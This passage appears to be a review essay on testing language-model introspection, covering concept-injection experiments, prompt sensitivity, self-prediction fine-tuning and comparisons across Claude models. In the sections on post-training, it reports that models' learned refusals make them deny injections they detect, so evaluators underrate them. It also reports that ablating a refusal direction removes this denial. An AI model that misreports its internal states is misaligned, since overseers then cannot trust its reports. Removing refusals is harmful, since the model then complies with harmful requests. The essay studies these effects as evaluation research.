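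Finding information inside a network also doesn't show that the network can report it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations for one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, a model whose developers published its weights from every stage of training. They asked the model which sentence it was, and also trained a linear probe to find it from the activations. Early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is exactly chance. The probe got 37.2% even before training, when the network's weights were random and it had no self-knowledge to elicit.

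The logit lens is better evidence than a probe because it uses the model's own output matrix and nobody trains it to find the injection. A "yes" at layer 60 is therefore closer to an answer than a pattern that only a separate classifier can detect. But a developer who wants the model to report problems in words can't use that "yes", except perhaps as a reason to try another prompt.

### The same prompts on other models

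Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the experiment on two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. With the true description of the injection, accuracy was as follows:

| Model | No document | Document on AI introspection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |

With the document, both Qwen models pass and Llama fails, but a researcher who compared the three models without it would conclude that only Llama can detect injections.

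Llama failed differently from Qwen-32B. With the document, it put a 97% probability on "yes" when there was no injection. Its accuracy of 37.9% then implies a probability of about 73% when there was one, so the injection made it *less* likely to say "yes". Qwen-32B did something similar with the poetic document, where an injection lowered "yes" from 47% to 30%. Answers that score well below chance still carry information about the injection, but a detector is unreliable if its answers reverse when the background text changes.

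Qwen2.5-72B also shows how wording can lead to a published negative result. Singh and colleagues had reported that the model did not reproduce the detection effect in their set-up. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found only weak detection with no document, but 79% to 94% accuracy with any of the five documents, including the one about vegetables.

### Asking where the injection was

Experimenters can tell the model that there was an injection and ask where it was, instead of asking whether there was one. A general push towards "yes" can't produce the right location, and a model that has learned to deny noticing anything has no chance to do so.

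*Detecting the Disturbance* shows how much this can matter. In Llama-3.1-8B, the general push accounted for the entire yes-or-no result. But when the experimenters injected a concept into one of ten numbered sentences and asked the same model which one, it was right 88% of the time at the best setting, compared with 10% for guessing. They moved the injection through all ten positions, so a preference for a particular number could not raise its score. When they made injections of different strengths into two sentences, the model identified the stronger one up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

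The model succeeded only when the injection was in the early layers, and by layer 11 its accuracy was at or below chance. According to *Detecting the Disturbance*, this is because the model needs 10 to 15 further layers to turn the disturbance into an answer, and meanwhile the disturbance fades as the activations drift back towards their normal values. An injection near the end leaves too few layers. Rubin and colleagues found a similar dependence in the finished OLMo model, which located the altered sentence 89.6% of the time when they altered layer 0 and 37.7% when they altered layer 6. Testing only layer 6 would have made the ability look much weaker.

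*Introspection via localization* (Godet, 2025) reports the highest figure. The test used five sentences, so guessing would be right 20% of the time, and Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, got 98%. Godet tested each of the model's 62 layers with 50 predictions, and 98% is the score at the best layer, where 49 of the 50 were correct. If the model had been guessing throughout, its best layer would typically have scored about 34%. Picking the best layer therefore doesn't explain the model's ability to locate the injection, but 98% probably overstates how well it would do at that layer in a new test.

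Godet's test also helped the model a lot by starting its reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE". The model only had to supply a number and never had to decide whether there was anything to find. Without trials where the right answer was "none", the test could not measure false alarms. Even the number may not be a report about internal states. When a reader of the post asked models which sentence was the most abstract, the models chose the injected sentence at least as often as in Godet's test, although Godet found chance-level results when asking which sentence they preferred. It is still disputed whether such detection is more than noticing an anomaly.

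Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, restored the "none" option and had models choose between it and ten positions. All three models located injections better than chance, but the results depended heavily on the position labels. Gemma-3-12B was right on 84% of injected trials when the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in order, and on 39% when they were number words in random order. With shuffled digits, Llama-3.1-8B chose a position in 26 of 30 trials that had no injection, and a forced choice between positions would have hidden these false alarms.

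### What a failure under one prompt supports

A failure under one prompt shows that the model did not report the kind of injection tested, at the layers and strength used, with that wording and readout. Whether the failure supports a broader conclusion depends on what else the experimenter tried.

Ten weak results from Qwen-32B could have misled an experimenter into a firm negative conclusion. Five of the six backgrounds gave accuracy of 61% or less under both the true and the false description. All ten of those prompts described tampering with the model's internals, while all six prompts with the vague description gave 68% or more. After the first failure, a prompt that did not say what the researchers had done to the model would have been more informative than one with a different background.

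The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that comparisons between models should always use the same scoring. Prompts can differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its potential. Giving Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-32B the same document, for example, helps one and harms the other. An old model and its successor could easily differ in the same way.

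### How a search for prompts can manufacture a success

Trying more prompts makes failure on all of them more informative and success on one of them less informative. Suppose a model can't detect injections, and an experimenter gives it 24 unrelated prompts with 100 trials each. Its true accuracy is 50% on every prompt, but the scores will vary by chance, and the highest will be about 60% on average. If each prompt has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71%.

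In the notation used earlier, the probability of the ability after a pass is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The search raises both the sensitivity *s* and the chance *f* that a model without the ability passes. Starting from 50%, with illustrative values for *s*:

| Procedure | *s* | *f* | After a pass | After a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One prompt, chosen in advance | 0.3 | 0.05 | 86% | 42% |
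| Best of 24 prompts | 0.9 | 0.71 | 56% | 26% |
| Best of 24 prompts, retested on new items | 0.85 | 0.05 | 94% | 14% |

The last row shows the remedy, which is to choose the prompt on one set of items and test it, unchanged, on another. The experimenter keeps nearly all the benefit of the search, and a useless prompt that passed the first test by chance has only a 5% chance of passing the second.

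Statisticians call the inflated score of the best candidate the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that it occurs when an experimenter uses the same data to pick the best prompt and to score it, even though choosing a prompt doesn't train the model. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) found that earlier research overestimated language models by choosing prompts with extra labelled examples. Prompts chosen without those examples scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best available. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the effect in systems that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts, choosing the best rewrite on 8 to 256 items and checking it on 600 others. On the new items, the winner's advantage shrank by about as much as would be expected from random noise.

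Large samples make it much easier to pick a prompt that will also do better on new data. In *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), researchers chose the best of 42 paraphrases of a prompt on 1,500 documents and tested it on another 1,500. Across 1,000 different splits, the chosen paraphrase beat the original prompt 989 times. With small samples, it's uncertain even which prompt is best. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed when the test conditions changed.

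Noise of this kind explains little of the variation in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' grid, because they read exact probabilities and averaged over 90 vectors. They also published all 24 results, so readers can see how unusual the best one is. They did select their nine concepts from a longer list, partly because the model detected those concepts well. The best score for identifying the concept also depends on how many prompts they tried. It rose from 1.36 bits in an earlier version of the study with 16 prompts to 1.66 bits in the later version with 24, and one of the new documents produced the higher score.

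For concept injection, then, the new items should include new concepts, not just new trials with the old ones. They should also include new trials without an injection, or the search may just find the prompt that makes the model say "yes" most often. Zou and colleagues meet part of this standard. They chose the layer and strength of the injection on one set of candidate tokens, reported results on another, and included trials without an injection. But the final test reused concepts from the 300 that each model had located best during calibration, so the scores apply to concepts already known to be easy to locate.

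With only nine concepts, a single split leaves very little to test on. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a way to make better use of a limited set of items. After the search, the experimenter fixes a shortlist of prompts, takes a pool of items that the search did not use, and splits the pool at random many times. In each split, one part is used to decide how much weight each prompt gets and the other to score the result. The average of these scores estimates how well the procedure for choosing a prompt works on new items, rather than how well one prompt happened to do on the old ones.

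Testing a prompt on new concepts doesn't correct for a question that is too easy. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' vague prompt was "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?" As the researchers acknowledge, a model could truthfully answer "yes" because thoughts of cats are still active, without having registered that anyone put them there. The prompt would probably do well on new concepts too, but its 84% would still not show that the model can tell when someone has tampered with it. Selecting prompts only by score will tend to favor ones like this, so experimenters have to decide beforehand which questions would count as testing the ability.

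## How training hides, reveals or creates the ability

Changing the prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so if a model passes a test only with a better prompt, it probably had the ability all along. Training does change the weights, so if a model passes only after further training, the training may have either revealed an ability or created one, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

### Self-prediction from 2023 to 2025

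Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 models a passage from a Wikipedia article or the first turn of a dialogue and asked which of five continuations would be their own. One option was the model's actual continuation, three came from other models, and the fifth was the original text. The prompt included one to ten solved examples. The three smaller models did no better than the 20% expected from guessing. The largest, davinci-003, scored 26% to 31% on Wikipedia and 30% to 37% on dialogue.

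GPT-4 did much better on dialogue, where it reached 59.9% with six-word continuations, than on Wikipedia, where it scored 17.9% to 27.4%. Chen and colleagues could not explain the difference. Even the 59.9% may reflect little self-knowledge, because the three other models were much weaker than GPT-4. If GPT-4 could rule out their continuations as clumsy, it would have scored about 50% by guessing between the remaining two.

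In 2024, Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tasks about a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. When Binder and colleagues ran it, GPT-4o scored 0.47 overall but only 0.26 on Predict Tokens, the task closest to self-prediction.

Binder and colleagues then showed that fine-tuning could improve models' poor self-prediction. They recorded a model's answers to ordinary prompts, turned them into about 30,000 questions and answers about its own behaviour, and trained the model on those. They drew the training examples from six datasets and tested the model on six others. For instance, a model might practise predicting the second letter of the next country it would name in a list, then be tested on the second letter of the next animal. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%, Llama 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5's from 16.3%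 to 37.3%.

Some of that gain may have come from greater compliance. Before training, models refused about half of the questions about themselves or answered in the wrong format, and Binder and colleagues scored those replies as wrong. If GPT-4o refused half and got 32.6% of all the questions right, it was right on about 65% of those it answered, which is better than it did after training. This estimate is rough because refusal rates may have differed between models and the questions they answered may have been easier. But we can't tell from the before-and-after scores whether the models gained self-knowledge or just became more willing to answer.

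All these models are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the difficulty remains. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes an "overwhelming failure" by models to estimate what they would have decided in different circumstances, and cites fine-tuning as something that helps.

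### Comparing a model with an outside predictor

Binder and colleagues' main experiment avoids the compliance problem because both models it compares have had the training and answer the questions. They first trained Llama 70B to predict its own behaviour, producing M1. This training slightly changed the model's behaviour, so they recorded M1's answers again. They then trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of M1's behaviour, producing M2. Both models then predicted what M1 would do on the six datasets that neither had trained on.

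Llama (M1) predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o (M2) predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time, which is the 17-point gap mentioned earlier. When Binder and colleagues swapped the roles, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%, so the gap can't be explained only by Llama being better at this kind of question. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points.

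GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, which suggests that M2 wasn't held back by a lack of data. If training made M1's behaviour more uniform and so easier to predict, this should have helped M2 as well, because M2 learned from M1's behaviour after the change. The result also held when Binder and colleagues rebalanced the test prompts so that the answers were as varied as before training.

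That check matters for any training of this kind, because training can make a model's account of itself match its behaviour by changing the behaviour. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, concedes that consistency "does not, by itself, guarantee transparency or honesty".

M1 also seemed to use information missing from its training examples, which recorded only its most likely answer to each prompt, not how likely the alternatives were. Suppose a model continues a list of animals with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A model with good self-knowledge should predict the second letter "a" with 70% probability. On this task, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced the average gap between its predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while training it to predict another model's behaviour reduced the gap only to 21.3.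 The improvement was less clear for some other properties Llama had to predict.

Binder and colleagues then changed a model's behaviour to see if its predictions would change too. They further trained the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour, using 1,000 answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On new prompts where it had changed GPT-4o's answer, the model's predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old answers.

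Binder and colleagues call the experiment indirect evidence because they argued, but did not test, that another model with the same training would not have shifted in the same way. The models' ability to predict themselves was also fragile, and they lost it when the researchers used more than 1,000 of Claude's answers.

### Where self-prediction training stopped working

Binder and colleagues suspect that the trained models simulate their own behaviour. Given the fragment "Near the summits of Mount", the earlier layers would compute the next word, "Fuji", and later layers would extract its second letter, "u". This would explain why a model's predictions change when its behaviour does, since the same computation produces both.

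It would also explain some of the failures. Trained models could not predict whether a film review they wrote would be positive, what they would call the main character of a story, or how long an answer would be. These properties depend on many words, and a model can't work through all of them internally before it starts its reply.

In another case, the training worked but did not show privileged access. Llama 70B learned to predict whether it would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?", which is close to what a developer might want to know. It was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o did just as well at predicting Llama's behaviour, with 76.5%, after training on the same examples.

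The training mostly didn't carry over to other kinds of self-knowledge either. GPT-4o's score on Predict Tokens rose from 0.26 to 0.41, while a comparison model trained on similar tasks, but not on predicting itself, stayed at 0.26. But GPT-4o's overall score on the Situational Awareness Dataset hardly moved, from 0.47 to 0.48, and it showed no clear improvement at coordinating with copies of itself.

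Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have no practical use, because anyone who wants to know what a model would do with a short prompt can just run it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation* lets a model do this itself, by querying its own API instead of guessing what it would say.

### Concept injection at each stage of training

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, looks for the training stage at which models start to detect injected concepts. The researchers used Lindsey's test, again with a second model as the grader.

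The base version of Gemma-3-27B reported an injected thought in 42.3% of trials without one and about 40% of trials with one, so its answers gave almost no information about whether a thought had been injected. The finished assistant gave no false alarms. It detected an average of 38% of injections across 500 concepts when the injection was made at a suitable layer and strength.

Base models are not trained to act as an assistant, so the question may have suited them badly, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Macar and colleagues gave the fully trained Gemma the same dialogue as plain text, without the markers that normally separate the speakers, it detected fewer injections but still gave no false alarms.

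OLMo-3.1-32B allowed a closer look, because its developers have published versions from several stages. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers. The next stage, direct preference optimisation or DPO, shows it pairs of answers and trains it to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Macar and colleagues tested these versions and then ran short training experiments of their own, each with the same 5,000 pairs from OLMo's general preference data:

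| Version of OLMo-3.1-32B | Detection rate minus false alarm rate, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Official, after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Official, after DPO | +9.8 |
| Supervised version plus the researchers' own DPO | +14.4 |
| The same, with preferred answers assigned at random | +0.6 |
| The same, with preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Supervised version trained only to imitate preferred answers | −13.5 |
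| Base version plus the researchers' own DPO | +8.4 |

The difference comes from contrasting a better answer with a worse one during training. Training on the better answers alone did not produce it, and neither did training on pairs with random preferences. Another training objective that contrasted the two answers worked about as well as DPO.

The subject of the pairs mattered much less. Pairs about multilingual tasks alone gave +14.9, pairs about code +8.3, and pairs about safety +3.8. OLMo didn't need examples of correct reports about injections, so DPO did not work by teaching it the answers to the test.

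The negative scores are harder to interpret. OLMo's supervised version was less likely to report an injection when there was one, so its answers did depend on the injection, but in the wrong direction. However, the grader counted incoherent replies as "no", and injections can make replies incoherent, which alone could produce a negative score without any self-knowledge.

These experiments also leave much unexplained. After the researchers' own DPO, OLMo both detected the injection and named the right concept in only 7% of injection trials. Their best attempt with Gemma's base model reached +4.6 points, while Google's finished assistant reached +38.2. Google's post-training must have included something that a short round of preference training lacks.

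### How post-training also hides it

Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, and often to deny having thoughts or feelings. Macar and colleagues suspected that this training makes models deny injections they have detected. They suppressed a direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusals and repeated the test with weaker injections. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. With equal numbers of trials with and without an injection, about nine in ten of Gemma's "yes" answers would be right. Gemma also named the right concept in 24.1% of injection trials, up from 4.6%.

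An evaluator could easily have missed an ability of this size. If the ordinary model detects 10.8% of injections, ten trials with randomly chosen concepts will produce no detections about 32% of the time.

Suppressing the refusal direction also helped in four other models, though by very different amounts. Suppressing a random direction of the same size did not help in most settings. Suppressing the refusal direction is useful for research but not as a fix, because a model that no longer refuses will also comply with harmful requests.

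The researchers got a similar result with further preference training on about 1,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, the preferred answer affirmed having internal states, or something that plays the same role, and the other denied it. This raised detection in most of the five models and kept false alarms near zero. Pairs that rewarded only emotional language produced many more false alarms, and pairs that rewarded hedging made no difference. Supervised training on the same material often made models report an injection whether or not one had occurred.

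The ordinary Gemma's 0% false alarm rate also depends on details of the prompt. Each question began with a trial number from 1 to 10. With some higher numbers, the model falsely reported detections, and "Trial 30" reliably made it report a thought about apples.

### Evidence carriers and gates

Macar and colleagues used transcoders to find out how Gemma arrives at its answer. Transcoders are separately trained networks that imitate part of a model but break its computation into features that are easier to interpret. The team found two groups of features that work in sequence.

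Gate features push the answer towards "no". They are most active when there is no injection, and they weaken when the experimenter adds or subtracts a strong concept vector. Evidence carriers are active in earlier layers, soon after the injection. Each responds to a disturbance in a particular direction, and responds more as the disturbance gets stronger. Some relate to the injected concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is "granite", while others relate to interjections and changes of subject. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and no small group is essential.

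An injection activates the evidence carriers, which suppress the gates, so the model no longer defaults to "no" and can answer "yes". Gemma detected "garlic" in all 100 trials and "silk" in none. The concepts it misses seem to suppress the gates too little.

The researchers checked this by changing the features directly. Setting the main gates back to their normal activity during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from an injection trial into a trial without one, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Removing the evidence carriers for the most important gate roughly doubled that gate's activity.

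That gate's characteristic response was much weaker in the base model, and it persisted when the researchers suppressed refusals. So post-training seems to have developed the gate, and the refusals the model learned in post-training are a separate obstacle.

Zou and colleagues found a similar arrangement without using transcoders or a grading model. They studied attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, in three smaller models. In each model, a group of 32 heads, or 3% to 4% of the total, influenced whether the model reported an injection. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the position it reported. When they combined the first group's outputs from one trial with the later heads' outputs from a trial with a different injection position, the answer usually followed the later heads. But when they reset the first group to its normal state,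 the model tended to answer "none", even though the later heads still carried the position.

The two studies agree on the general mechanism but not on which components carry it out. Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered much in Gemma-3-27B, and traced detection mainly to the MLPs, the other main component of each layer. The studies may differ because they used different tasks. Zou and colleagues tested only finished assistants, so we can't tell from their result when in training the gate heads appeared. Both accounts could help explain why Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw signs of detection inside Qwen-32B that faded before they reached the answer.

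### One vector added to every trial

Macar and colleagues also trained Gemma to do the task, in a way that left almost no room to teach it anything. They froze the model's weights and trained only a bias vector, a fixed list of 5,376 numbers that they added at one layer on every trial. That is about one number for every five million of Gemma's weights. They trained it on 8,000 examples covering 400 concepts, and about half of the examples had no injection.

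On 100 new concepts, Gemma's detection rate rose by 74.7 percentage points with no false alarms. The share of trials in which it both detected the injection and named the concept rose by 54.7 points.

Because the vector is the same on every trial, it can't carry information about whether there was an injection or what was injected. The rest of the network has to supply that information, and the vector can only change how the network uses it. The vector helped most where detection already worked to some extent, and it helped even when the injection was at a later layer than the vector. Macar and colleagues conclude that it mainly makes the model more assertive in its reports and lowers the threshold for answering "yes".

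However, with the vector in place, the most important gate mattered less and features in later layers mattered more. The trained model may therefore have reached its answers somewhat differently, using parts that were already present but had contributed little.

### Training models to introspect in 2026

Ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model far more. In Ferrara's positive control, it produced a perfect score on a test that untrained models fail. Macar and colleagues cite a similar result by Rivera and Africa, whose fine-tuned models detected up to 95.5% of injections of new concepts, without false alarms. That training also weakened the models' refusals.

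Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained small Llama models to say which of ten sentences contained an injection. They varied the layer and strength of the injection during training and tested the models on new concepts:

| Model | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Best setting before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 15.4% |
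| Llama-3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 100% |
| Llama-8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 100% |

The averages cover many layers and injection strengths, and guessing would give 10%. Before training, the two larger models could already do the task perfectly at some settings, so training mostly widened the range of injections they could locate. In a separate survey of untrained models, Hahami and colleagues found lower peaks of about 65% and 88%, still far above chance.

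Llama-1B differs because it did no better than guessing on average and barely better at its best setting. Its best result came after about 2,000 examples. Hahami and colleagues say that training "unlocks" a capacity the small model already had, but their results fit equally well with the model having learned a new skill.

A second task asked the model which of two sentences had the stronger injection. Llama-1B never trained on this task, yet its average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the trained model performed at about chance on average. Some transfer may still have occurred, because accuracy at its best setting rose from 49.9% to 100%, which is very unlikely to be luck. But given the overall average, accuracy at the other settings must have averaged about 50% or less. A developer who didn't know the layer and strength of an injection could not rely on the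 model's answers.

Training on random noise instead of concept vectors brought Llama-1B to only 14.9%, so training on one kind of disturbance did not make it good at detecting another. Like Godet's test, this one had no trials without an injection, so the model's false alarm rate is unknown.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, asked whether self-prediction can appear without training on questions about oneself. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to answer 500 ordinary questions with labels chosen at random from a list of 50. They then asked it what its first or second word would be. Its answers improved, although it had never trained on such questions.

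The random labels are useful because neither general knowledge nor another model's habits could help the model answer. But the experiment has a weakness that Binder and colleagues took care to avoid. The question about the first word has the same answer as the original prompt, so the model could succeed by ignoring the question and giving the label it had learned. The experimenters also restricted its output to the 50 labels, which makes this shortcut easier. Predicting the second word is a better test because the model has to skip the first.

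The same researchers found that models without special training predicted themselves better, on average, than other models predicted them. But those other models were at a greater disadvantage than Binder and colleagues' M2, which, unlike them, had been trained on examples of the target's behaviour.

In another of their tests, GPT-5.2 had to predict, without reasoning first, what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers to the dilemma were. Naphade and colleagues found that asking Qwen3-32B for a prediction spread its attention more evenly over the text of the dilemma, which accounted for about 24% of the change in one example. The model may therefore have been drawing on more of the dilemma rather than on knowledge of itself.

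### Whether the ability was there before training

Researchers need to know whether the model already had a working way to turn the information inside it into an answer. Finding the information there isn't enough, because in a concept-injection test the experimenter puts it there, and Rubin and colleagues could partly recover it with a probe even from a network with random weights. Researchers can look at how little training the skill took, whether it transfers, whether the model beats an outside predictor, and whether its reports change when its state does.

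A little training is less likely than a lot to have built a complicated skill from nothing. The bias vector is the best evidence that a skill was already there, because training it changed so little of the model. Self-prediction is weak evidence, since it took 30,000 examples and Binder and colleagues varied the amount of data only for the outside predictor. If M1 had done nearly as well after 100 examples, an existing skill would be much easier to believe in. But some skills are simple enough to learn quickly, as Llama-1B may have done. Giving the same training to a model that probably lacks the ability helps show whether the training revealed the skill or created it. Gemma's base model gained little from a short round of preference training, so whatever Google's assistant can do could not be brought out of the base model that easily. Fine-tuning may also give early warning of what later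 models will do without it.

Successful transfer is stronger evidence for a real ability than failed transfer is against one. A model that has only learned the answers to one task would not be expected to improve on a different one, but a real ability can also be narrow. Self-prediction transferred to new datasets but not to longer answers or most other tests of self-knowledge, which suggests a limited skill. The bias vector transferred to new concepts and injection layers. OLMo's preference training transferred furthest, because general-purpose preference pairs improved the model's reports about injections.

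Comparing a model with an outside predictor shows where the model's facts came from. M1 and M2 trained on the same examples, so M1's extra accuracy must have come from M1 itself. Song and colleagues would also want the outside predictor to have as much computation as the model. Even then, the comparison can't show when M1 learned to use the information it had, because training could have taught it to apply existing mechanisms to a new kind of question. In concept injection, an outside predictor that reads only the prompt has no evidence of the injection, because the text is the same either way.

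If a model's reports change when its state changes, they can't just be memorised facts. GPT-4o partly passed this test after training on Claude's answers. Each pair of concept injection trials also tests this, and the experiments on gates identify some of the steps between the change in state and the report. This evidence shows that the trained model's reports depend on its state, but not that they could have done so before training.

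Training probably taught Binder and colleagues' models at least part of the skill of reporting facts about themselves that were already present. Before this training, GPT-4o and Llama 70B showed faint signs of the skill. Their predictions matched their own behaviour better than other models' behaviour, although only GPT-4o did better than always guessing the most common answer, and only slightly.

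In Gemma, one part of post-training seems to have developed the ability to tell injections from ordinary trials, while another seems to have taught the model refusals that kept it from reporting many injections. With the bias vector, the model showed much more of this ability than the ordinary assistant had. So the ability was latent in the finished assistant, but there is little evidence that it was latent in the base model. For Llama-1B, the simplest reading is that fine-tuning taught it the task.

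OLMo's supervised version failed and its preference-trained version passed, and both results could be correct because the model had changed in between. By contrast, Gemma's failure to report most weak injections was largely a failure of the test. Evaluators comparing an old model with its successor therefore need to know how each was post-trained, since different post-training can turn a fail into a pass even if the models are the same size.

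## Concept injection across Claude models and the question of sudden arrival

Lindsey ran the concept-injection test on nine Claude models, so the results may show how the ability changed across one developer's releases. The models came from three of Anthropic's size tiers, with Haiku the smallest, Sonnet the middle one and Opus the largest. From oldest to newest, they were Haiku 3, Sonnet 3, Opus 3, Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. This is roughly their order of general ability, although Opus 3 beats the 3.5 models in some areas.

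For each model, Lindsey tried four injection strengths at layers spread through the network, with 50 trials of each combination, and then compared the models at their best settings. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials, and no model gave a false alarm in the control trials. But ten successes in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 34%, so small differences between models mean little.

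The two newest models are far ahead of the others, but Lindsey says only that general improvements in intelligence seem to help, not that the ability arrived with Opus 4. Several of the results fit poorly even with this weaker claim.

### Results that don't follow general ability

Among the other seven models, success on the test did not strongly correlate with capability. If capability were the main cause of success, scores should have risen fairly steadily from Haiku 3 to Sonnet 4.

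Post-training complicates the comparison further. Lindsey also tested unreleased "helpful-only" variants, which share base models with the released versions but were post-trained to minimise refusals. Some of them gave many false alarms, but the variants of Opus 3, Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.5 correctly reported injections significantly more often than they reported ones that weren't there. Either the usual post-training had hidden an ability in these older models, or the helpful-only post-training had created one. In both cases, the base models could already support some detection well before Opus 4.

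The comparison also has few data points within each tier. Anthropic released no Opus model between Opus 3 and Opus 4, and Opus 4.1 is an update of Opus 4, so the Opus line offers little more than a before-and-after comparison. Lindsey acknowledges that the nine models differ in many ways, making it hard to say what caused the differences in their scores.

Even Opus 4.1's success depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey left out the explanation of injected thoughts and just asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", an injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested the model had noticed the injected concept. In one, after an injection of "amphitheaters", the model described "architectural spaces layered within my processing".

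Lindsey also checked whether the model claimed to detect a thought only because this let it talk about the injected concept. Lindsey modified the prompt to tell the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could bring up the injected concept either way. The model still succeeded on 18% of trials.

### The same models on other tests

Lindsey's other experiments point to different times for the ability's arrival. In one, Lindsey gave the model an ordinary sentence and injected an unrelated concept, such as bread, into the activations for that sentence. In one conversation Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind, and in another asked it to repeat the sentence exactly. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best at getting both right, but all the models did well above chance. A researcher using only this test would have concluded that the Claude 3 models already had the ability.

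In another experiment, Lindsey made the model answer with an unrelated word and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Models usually called the word an accident, but they were more likely to accept it as intentional if Lindsey had injected the matching concept into the activations before the forced word. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, though many older models showed it too. In Opus 4.1, it peaked at a layer just over halfway through the network, while performance on the standard detection test peaked about two thirds of the way through. The two tests therefore probably rely on different mechanisms, which may have appeared at different times.

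When Lindsey simply asked models what they were thinking about, Sonnet 4, as well as the two Opus models, named the injected concept significantly more often than the other models did. This test is easier because a tendency to talk about the concept is enough to pass it.

In the last experiment, Lindsey told models to think about a word, or not to think about it, while they copied out an unrelated sentence. All of the models represented the word more strongly in their activations when told to think about it than when told not to, but the difference was usually larger in earlier and less capable models. Lindsey notes that this kind of control may not require introspection.

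### The debate over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about whether other abilities arrive suddenly. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if models performed at random up to a certain scale and well above random beyond it. Their examples included multi-step reasoning. If large models could acquire skills that smaller ones showed no sign of, developers would have trouble predicting what the next model could do.

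Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, scores such as exact-match accuracy rise sharply, while the probabilities the model gives to the right tokens improve smoothly and predictably. If a model gets each token of a *k*-token answer right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^*k*. For a ten-token answer, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, so steady improvement on each token can look like a sudden jump in accuracy.

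*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the reply's argument was about predictability. If an ability counts as emergent because nobody could have predicted it, and a smoother score would have made it predictable, then the emergence was a mirage. The reply did not mean that all-or-nothing scores are wrong.

Later work found jumps that a smoother score does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models saved at different points in training on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. It measured accuracy, the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. A lower Brier score is better, and spreading probability evenly over four options gives 0.75. All three measures improved only after the model's pre-training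 loss, its average error in predicting the next token, fell below a certain level.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a different kind of discontinuity. The researchers trained models to do addition from different random starting points and tested them on numbers of unfamiliar length. The results fell into separate clusters rather than spreading around an average. To check whether exact-match scoring had caused the clusters, the researchers also scored each model by its worst error on any single token, which changes smoothly, and the clusters remained.

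This matters for comparisons between product releases, where there is usually only one finished model of each kind. If training produces a skill 30% of the time at one scale and 60% at the next, the chance of getting it has risen gradually, but a comparison of one model from each scale may still show a sudden jump, or even a step backwards.

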